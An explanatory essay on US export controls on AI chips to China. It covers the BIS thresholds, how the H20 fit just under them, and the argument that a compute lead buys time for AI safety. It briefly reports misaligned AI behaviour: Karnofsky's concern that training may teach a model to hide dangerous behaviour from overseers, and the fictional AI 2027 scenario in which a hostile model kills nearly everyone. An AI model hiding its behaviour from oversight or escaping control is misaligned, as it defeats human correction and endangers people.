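# The safety case for US chip export controls on China, and what the 2025 reversals show

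## What are the AI chip controls, and what do they limit?

The US controls on AI chips are export rules that restrict sales of the fastest AI processors to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of them in October 2022 and widened them in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the government dropped one large extension of the rules and let some chip sales to China resume. Some supporters of the controls worried mainly about the safety of AI itself, and expected an American lead in computing power to give American developers time to be careful. The rules are narrower and more technical than the phrase "chip ban" suggests, and whether the safety argument holds, and whether it ever influenced the US government, depends partly on what they restrict.

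### Why advanced AI needs so many chips

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs it on an enormous body of text or images, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged. Each answer takes far less computation than training, but a service with millions of users still needs a great many chips. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips, which the industry association SIA (2025) calls AI accelerators, are specialised processors that do huge numbers of these multiplications at once.

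A BIS rule of January 2025 set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). Nvidia's H100, a chip that American developers bought in very large numbers from 2023, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would take around 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 of them would take about two months. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

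Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, comes from clusters of chips working together in data centres. It depends on more than the speed of each processor. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so even fast processors sit idle if the connection between chips (the interconnect) or the memory delivers data too slowly.

Few firms can supply advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. According to Gibson Dunn, the United States and its allies held a large technological advantage in chips, chipmaking machines, the parts of those machines, and chip design software when BIS wrote the first rule. A regulator can monitor a handful of companies shipping expensive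 hardware much more easily than it can control ideas or code, which anyone can copy.

### How a control works

BIS requires an export licence, meaning its permission, for some of these sales rather than banning them outright. It lists items by code (3A090 for advanced AI chips) and specifies the destinations for which a seller needs a licence. It then decides each application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses. Under case-by-case review it may grant the licence or refuse it, and under a presumption of approval it normally grants it. When it issued the first chip rule, BIS expected the new requirements to bring in 1,600 extra applications a year.

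For the most advanced chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applies the presumption of denial to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and nearly twenty others. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies and institutes, and a seller may need a licence to ship even ordinary American goods to a listed buyer.

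Most of these chips are made outside the United States, so BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rules. Under the version for AI chips, a foreign-made chip falls under US law if the seller knows it is going to a restricted destination and the chip is the product of either certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some American tools or software, so in principle the rule covers nearly every advanced chip in the world.

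The controls also cover chips designed in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Chinese firm that designs a fast chip with American software and sends the design file to TSMC for manufacture. The firm needs a US licence to send the file. If it sends the file without one and TSMC makes the chip, TSMC may be part of the violation too. The weakness is that a manufacturer cannot tell a chip's speed from the design file and relies mostly on what the customer tells it. In 2023 BIS responded by making any planned product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory a warning sign that the manufacturer must investigate.

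### What the rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 added

BIS's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, controlled a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Multiplying by it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The rule also restricted chipmaking tools and parts for Chinese supercomputers, and required a licence for Americans who help Chinese plants make advanced chips.

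The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia kept the processing speed, slowed the interconnect to below 600 gigabytes a second, and legally sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China. According to CSET, BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test. It kept the speed measure almost unchanged under the name total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density is a rough sign of how modern a chip is, since newer manufacturing fits more processing power into the same area. BIS added density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and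 Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. Lowering the speed limit instead would have caught old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards, which the government did not want to control.

BIS set these thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

| What the seller needs for a sale to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | any |
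| Full licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| Nothing under the chip thresholds | all other combinations | |

Chips for other uses face lighter controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, is fast enough that exporting it to China requires the 25-day notice, but not a full licence.

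The 2023 rule also covered Chinese buyers abroad. It extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and for the first time based a control on where a buyer was headquartered. CSET judged that BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, would probably grant one for a French cloud company there, and would review an application for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case. Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, known as remote access, and CSET said at the time that BIS would probably address this gap next.

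In April 2024, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) made corrections that, among other changes, split the licence exception for slower chips in two, one part with the notice requirement and one without. The next large step, in December 2024, dealt mainly with China's ability to make its own AI chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. A Chinese company that produces a good processor still needs this memory to build a competitive AI chip. The package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and a companion rule added 140 names to the Entity List, by the count in Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced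 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). New foreign direct product rules extended the tool controls to equipment that other countries make with American technology.

### The H100 and the H20 by the numbers

Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits for the fastest version of the chip. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half as high. The export rules count only the speed without sparsity and multiply it by the number of bits, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip is half as fast and each operation counts double. National Law Review (2026) also lists 15,832 for the H100, and the same figure for its successor, the H200.

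Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its speed is usually given as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, and multiplying 296 by the bit length of 8 gives 2,368. Both chips have the same basic design, and their area is usually given as 814 square millimetres.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 1,979 | 296 |
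| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Needed for a sale to China under the 2023 thresholds | Full licence, normally refused | Nothing |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800, so the chip is restricted whatever its area. The H20 falls just outside even the notice requirement. The first notice band starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's is 2,368. The second starts at a TPP of 1,600 but applies only to chips with a performance density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. On a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same TPP would have triggered the notice requirement. These narrow margins strongly suggest that the H20 was designed to fit the rule.

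TPP measures arithmetic and ignores memory. The H20's memory is, by the usual figures, faster than the H100's (about 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 in Nvidia's datasheet), and memory speed often limits inference on large models more than arithmetic does. The H20 was therefore a weak chip for training but a rather good one for running trained models. The thresholds also apply to each chip, not to a buyer's total. Roughly seven H20s have the TPP of one H100, and the 2023 thresholds did not limit how many H20s a Chinese company could buy. Seven slower chips use more power than one fast one and lose more time passing data to each other, but they are still useful. For chips under the thresholds, the rule made computing power more expensive for Chinese developers without capping it.

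BIS can also demand a licence by writing to a company directly, so staying under the thresholds did not protect the H20 for good. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted sales of the chip in April 2025 and let them resume three months later.

### Misuse and misalignment

People who support chip controls on safety grounds worry about two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that people, including governments, use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons design. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, in the worst case beyond human control. This can lead to disaster even if everyone involved has good intentions.

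Chip controls help prevent misuse directly by keeping hardware from governments or groups that might do harm with powerful AI. For this purpose, chips for inference matter as much as chips for training, because an attacker needs to run a model but may not need to train one. BIS reasoned similarly in December 2024, when it listed weapons development by non-experts and offensive cyber operations among the uses that advanced memory could support, alongside its older concern about the Chinese military.

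Denying China chips does much less to prevent misalignment. A model that an American company trains on a hundred thousand H100s can be misaligned whether or not anyone in China owns one. Fewer chips in China may mean fewer dangerous models there, but the most capable systems, which on this view are the most worrying, would still come from the companies with the most chips. To reduce that risk, chip controls have to change how the leading developers behave, most plausibly by giving them more time.

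### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS releases the first rule on AI chips and chipmaking tools; the chip thresholds take effect on 21 October.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS issues the second rule, with the TPP and density thresholds; BIS sets 17 November as its effective date.
- **4 April 2024:** BIS publishes corrections to the 2023 rule.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
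- **13 January 2025:** BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, with worldwide licensing for AI chips and controls on some model weights.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS publishes a rule on due diligence for advanced chips.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration halts sales of the H20 to China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI diffusion rule and will not enforce it.
- **July 2025:** The administration tells Nvidia that H20 sales may resume.
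- **August 2025:** The government announces a 15 percent charge on those sales, according to Becher.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.
- **16 November 2026:** BIS posts the remote access rule, as National Law Review reports.
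- **19 November 2026:** The remote access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI diffusion rule.

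## How is a lead in computing power supposed to make AI safer?

Supporters of the controls who worry about misalignment mostly rely on the lead-time argument. It holds that if American developers have much more compute than Chinese ones, the leading developers can slow down for safety without a Chinese company overtaking them. People usually make the argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has six premises:

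1. More compute makes AI models more capable.
2. Export controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers have.
3. American developers therefore reach each level of capability some months before Chinese ones.
4. The leading developer can use those months to test its models and to work on alignment, that is, on preventing misalignment.
5. The leading developer will use the months that way.
6. This work lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

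The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, however good the evidence for the others. For example, a two-year lead does nothing about misalignment if nobody uses the time for safety work. The lead also has to be long enough, since a company that is only a week ahead can't slow down by more than a week without losing its lead, even if it wants to.

### Facts and motives

A lot of evidence suggests that AI models trained with more compute are more capable. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this link with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase adds a similar step, and he compares one such step to the difference between an undergraduate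 and someone with a PhD. If he is right about the shape of this curve, the capability gap between two developers depends much more on the ratio of their compute than on the absolute number of chips.

Whether the controls reduce China's compute is also a question of fact. Amodei accepts that smugglers can bring in tens of thousands of chips. He argues that a billion dollars of trade can stay hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. He expects AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, so he thinks the controls can work despite substantial smuggling.

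The lead-time argument also depends on when powerful AI arrives. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects the controls to work for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. He accepts that limit because he thinks the critical period falls within those years. The argument gives someone who expects powerful AI only in the 2040s little reason to support the controls.

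Whether the United States can use its lead to make AI safer depends partly on competition at home, because individual companies decide, at least at first, whether to slow down. A company two years ahead of the best Chinese developer may be only a few weeks ahead of another American one, which will overtake it if it pauses. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Amodei said that a single law can bind all the Western companies, so that each knows the others are taking the same precautions, but that nothing comparable can bind the United States and China. His version of the argument therefore requires legislation as well as a lead in computing power.

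The claim that the leader will use the time for safety depends on the leader's motives. A lead removes one reason to hurry, but a company may have others, such as revenue or a wish to extend its lead. In July 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. In Wiblin's summary, Karnofsky strongly rejects the common view that all the developers wish they could slow down and feel forced to race. If he is right, removing Chinese competition will not be enough to slow them down.

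The claim that safety work reduces the risk is also empirical, and probably the hardest to check. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, warns that developers who train dangerous behaviour out of a system may unwittingly train it to hide that behaviour until humans can no longer stop it. Six months of ordinary testing could then produce a model that only looks safer. He also expects that making a system safe enough to sell takes much less effort than making it robustly safe, and partly a different kind. A company might therefore do only what its customers required and believe it had used its lead well.

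Besides the six premises, the argument needs the assumption that it would be worse for the follower to overtake than for the leader to hurry. A leader that cared only about misalignment, and thought its rival equally careful, could stop and let the rival go ahead. Supporters assume either that Chinese developers would take fewer precautions or that the Chinese government would misuse what they built. The case for chip controls as a protection against misalignment therefore usually includes a claim about misuse.

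### Versions of the argument

#### Karnofsky: cautious and incautious actors

Karnofsky's essay presents the most general version of the argument. He writes about "cautious" and "incautious" actors, which may be companies or governments, and does not discuss chip exports. He compares them to racers crossing a minefield in which a single mine can endanger everyone. The cautious actors have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough not to set off a mine. He hopes that together they will always be powerful enough to stop the others from deploying misaligned systems, or to prevent those systems from causing a catastrophe.

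Karnofsky thinks a lead can be used for alignment work and for what he calls defensive deployment. Once cautious actors have systems they can trust, he argues, they should urgently put them to work, for example on finding and repairing security holes before someone less careful releases a dangerous system. A leader that used its whole lead on testing would have no time left for this. He is not very hopeful either way. Even if safety added only about 10 percent to the effort of building a powerful system, he thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many players might try to skip the extra work.

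This essay's argument supports export controls only if the cautious actors are in the United States or allied countries and the incautious ones are in China. Karnofsky does not claim this, and it is not obvious. An American company can be incautious too, and a general compute lead helps it as much as it helps a careful one.

#### Aschenbrenner: a lead to cash in

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage. He expects the dangerous period to be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, making progress extremely fast. He thinks developers may need to pause for six months during this period, or move a large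 share of their compute from capabilities to alignment. If the US has a healthy lead over China, its developers can use part of that lead to do so. With a two-month lead, they would have no margin, and he thinks they would almost certainly keep racing. He would like the lead to be two years.

He calls the export controls "incredibly prescient", but he thinks electric power would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and China builds power plants much faster than the United States. In 2024 he thought China could probably make decent AI chips in large numbers within a few years, at two to three times the cost for the same performance. China could absorb the extra cost because manufacturing is a small part of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips are only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre.

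He therefore expects the American lead to come mainly from algorithms, the methods developers use to turn compute into capability. He thought this advantage might soon be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that China could easily steal it because American laboratories were poorly protected. A reader can accept his case for the value of a lead and still conclude that laboratory security deserves more attention than export licences.

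#### Amodei: a buffer to spend

Amodei has made the case several times, with different emphasis. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He called this strategy an entente. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

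In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argues almost entirely from military power. If China gets millions of chips, he expects a bipolar world in which both the United States and China have powerful AI, and China might put more of its talent and capital into military uses. If China doesn't get them, he expects a unipolar world for a while, in which the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He says he wants to keep China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits of AI in science and medicine. The essay does not argue that a lead would give American companies time to work on safety.

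Amodei made that argument a few days later, when Schneider asked how someone who had warned about races came to support export controls. If the United States is two years ahead, Amodei said, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries are level, each has to fear both that the other's systems are unsafe and that the other will dominate it. A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, but accelerating leaves less time for careful work. Amodei likes export controls because they widen the gap without reducing that time. He added that the approach might be futile.

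Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the lead as a "buffer" that democratic countries can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while still comfortably beating the autocracies. He expects this to allow only a "slight moderation" of the pace, and calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable. So the safety benefit he claims for the controls is fairly modest. He also has a commercial interest, since the controls hold back companies that compete with his own, although this does not make his argument wrong.

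#### AI 2027: the same lead, two endings

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. According to the discussion at *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the company's model Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and Agent-4 is hostile. OpenBrain finds signs of Agent-4's hostility when its Chinese rival is only about two months behind, and a committee must decide whether to keep using the model.

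The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, largely for fear of China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, then shuts the model down and returns to an older one. From that older model, the company builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the government gives OpenBrain the use of other American companies' chips, which protects its lead over China during the slowdown.

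Both endings start with the same two-month lead. They differ because of the committee's decision, which depends on evidence that something is wrong. Amodei's six months are a precaution that a country could plan years ahead, while OpenBrain slows down in an emergency, with a lead that Aschenbrenner would consider hopelessly short. The story illustrates how a short lead might be enough, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence that one would be.

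### From a compute ratio to months

None of these versions says how large a compute advantage has to be to give a lead of a certain length. A simple model gives a rough answer. Call the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's R, and the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year g. After t years the follower has g^t times its present compute. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t equals R, so

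t = log R / log g

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, a round figure for illustration. Tenfold growth then takes t = log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

Developers also find better algorithms that need less computation for the same capability. If these improvements are worth a further factor of three each year, the follower's "effective compute" grows fifteenfold a year. The lead, t, then falls to log 10 / log 15, or 0.85 years (about ten months), although the leader still has ten times as many chips.

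| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Lead if effective compute grows 5 times a year | Lead if it grows 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 30 times | 25 months | 15 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 20 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Amodei's team estimated a factor of 1.68 a year in 2020, and in January 2025 he guessed about 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of 13 months at the older rate and nine months at the newer one. Nine months is probably a little too short, because his guess includes gains from better hardware, some of which are already counted in the growth in compute.

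At fifteenfold annual growth, each halving of China's compute adds about three months to America's lead, whether China starts with half of America's compute or a twentieth. A two-year lead would require 15 × 15 = 225 times China's effective compute. A tenfold advantage in chips would therefore give far less than the two-year lead that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both use as an example, unless America also had much better algorithms and kept them.

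#### What the model assumes

This calculation is based on the follower's compute continuing to grow at the stated rate. The leader's growth doesn't affect how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, but it does affect whether the next lead is longer or shorter. If the controls held China's growth in chips to threefold a year and its algorithms still improved threefold, a tenfold gap would amount to a lead of almost 13 months instead of ten. The gap would also widen every year if American compute kept growing fivefold.

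Another assumption is that both sides have equally good algorithms. If the leader's are ten times better, as Aschenbrenner thought possible, a tenfold lead in chips becomes a hundredfold lead in effective compute, and the lead in time grows from ten months to 20. If the other side stole the algorithms, the lead would shrink back to ten months. It would have no lead to close on a particular model if it stole that model's weights, since it could then run the model without training it.

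The ratio also has to compare single projects rather than countries, and this may be the weakest point. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute but divides it equally among five companies, while China pools everything in one national project. Each American company then has only twice the compute of the Chinese project, which gives it a lead of about three months. Finally, the model treats compute as the only bottleneck, but a shortage of electric power or skilled staff could also delay either side.

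#### What a pause costs

The same model shows how much of its lead a leader would lose by slowing down. At fifteenfold yearly growth, the follower's effective compute rises in six months by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. If a leader with a tenfold advantage paused for those six months, its advantage would fall to about 2.6 times, and its lead would shrink from ten months to four. Giving half its compute to alignment research would shorten the lead less, by about three months, because it would only halve the leader's advantage.

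Stopping all work is an extreme case, however. A company that delays its next model can keep building data centres. When it resumes, it still has its advantage in chips and regains part of the lead it lost. Amodei's picture of spending a buffer may therefore overstate how much of its lead a company loses by pausing.

#### What faster progress does to a month

If the ratio between the leader's compute and its rival's stays fixed, faster progress shortens the leader's lead in time. Suppose AI systems take over much of the research and algorithms improve a hundredfold a year instead of threefold. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute then grows 500-fold a year, and a tenfold advantage lasts a little over four months. The leader would fall behind if it paused for six months, whereas at the old rate it would still be ahead.

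The gap in capability is a factor of ten in effective compute in both cases, but when progress is faster the gap spans less time, so each month accounts for more of it. Aschenbrenner suggests that in an intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. A month's delay at that point would postpone much more danger than a month's delay today, but it would also use up a larger share of the leader's lead.

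Whether developers can also make more safety progress in a month depends on who does the research. People need about as long as before to design an experiment and argue about what it means, so they would get less done in four months than in ten. AI systems could do alignment research much faster, but developers would then have to trust systems whose alignment is in doubt.

But the country with more chips may also enter the fast period first and pull away while its rival is still progressing at the old rate, because the AI systems that do the research need chips to run on. This is what Amodei means when he writes that a temporary lead might become durable. A modest advantage in chips would then matter far more than the table suggests, at least if the leader did not use it to slow down.

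### Other safety reasons for the controls

People who worry about AI safety have at least three other reasons to support chip controls, not all of which depend on the leader slowing down.

**A lead could leave fewer frontier developers to coordinate.** Safety rules are easier to agree on and enforce when few companies can build the most capable models, and easier still when all of them are under one government. Early in 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build frontier or near-frontier models, and one in China. He told Schneider that the Chinese company's place in that group would depend on how many chips it could get. If it dropped out, American law would reach every company on his list. Unlike the lead-time argument, this one does not depend on companies slowing down voluntarily, because a law can require them to. Both arguments fail if Chinese developers keep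 up despite the controls. This one also needs a legislature that is willing to act, and Amodei complained in 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest proposals he favours.

**A lead could reduce misuse by or through an authoritarian state.** In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that the Chinese government could use powerful AI for mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and swarms of autonomous weapons, and so make its rule almost impossible to overthrow. He calls blocking chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single action against this. Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit also begins with the need for democracies to lead in AI and to prevent authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance. Terrorists or criminals could also use a powerful model whose weights a Chinese company had released. This reason for the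 controls would mostly hold even if the lead-time argument failed, because it requires the controls to limit what China can build or run but doesn't require American companies to slow down or do alignment work. Amodei wanted to ban the H20 as well, because newer models rely increasingly on inference. However, the controls do nothing to stop an American government from misusing AI, and he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as his next concern after China.

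**Less total compute.** The controls could make AI safer by reducing the number of AI chips in the whole world, but it is doubtful that they do. With fewer chips, AI would advance more slowly everywhere, and researchers would have more time to understand it before it became dangerous. In principle, this reason would also hold even if nobody chose to slow down. But as long as buyers elsewhere want more chips than the factories can make, a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in China goes to someone else, very likely an American developer. The world's total then stays about the same, and the frontier may even advance a little faster. The total would fall only if losing Chinese customers led manufacturers to build less capacity and China did not make up the difference with its own chips.

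## How long is the American lead, and did the controls create it?

In 2026 the best American AI models were roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on who measured and on which tasks. That is far less than the two years Amodei and Aschenbrenner use in their examples, and a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. The American lead in computing power is much larger, at around seven to one. The controls almost certainly explain part of that ratio, but it is harder to say how many months of the lead in models they explain.

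### The gap between models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and chips, measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the best American model had the same score, treating a difference of up to one point as a tie. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four. It was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. At the end of 2025 the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

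The US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April 2026. CAISI (2026) compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks using a method from exam research, which assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

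DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only two months, mainly because the company chose different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI also chose its tests in advance. But it has an interest in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, counts advancing American leadership in AI among its purposes.

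#### Open and closed models

Two widely quoted figures measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones, rather than how far China trails the United States. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

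These gaps are between open and closed models. They resemble the gap between the countries because nearly all leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly don't. But Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max only as a service, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That model scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index, while an open-weight Qwen3 model from the previous month scored 145, so comparing only open-weight models would have suggested that China was ahead. If Chinese companies started keeping their best models closed, the gap between open and closed models would widen even if the gap between the countries stayed the same.

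All these figures also depend on release dates. A company that tests a finished model for three months before releasing it looks three months slower than it is.

#### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up (quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Moonshot's own results were more mixed. Scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted Kimi K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of Fable 5 on 12.

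A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its cyber skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the flaws. The results cover only cyber skills, and the institutes call them preliminary. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess.

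China's progress in practical use may matter more than the exact length of the lead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

| Measured by | Date | What the figure compares | Gap |
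|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | to December 2025 | US and Chinese models, all-round | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, all-round | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open-weight and closed models, all-round | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |

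The American lead can shrink in months without shrinking in capability if models are improving faster. At the end of 2025 the best American model was about nine points above the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's index, a lead of about eight months. In the first months of 2026 the average gap between open and closed models was eight points, but only four months. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of models, but it is consistent with faster progress.

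### The gap in compute

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, this roughly sevenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about nine months. That is close to the measured gap between American and Chinese models, but the conversion is so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

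The estimate is based on where chips are, not on who uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, tries to count everything that Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad:

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
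| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. In a companion article in ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimates how much compute China's AI companies need, and also arrives at 2.8 million. He warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

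Other published ratios of US to Chinese compute vary widely. King's College London cites figures for summer 2025 that give the United States about a hundred times China's compute and put China behind India. Such counts probably miss most of China's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who worked with similar data, call the Chinese figures lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports China's own total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops at 16 bits, which is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

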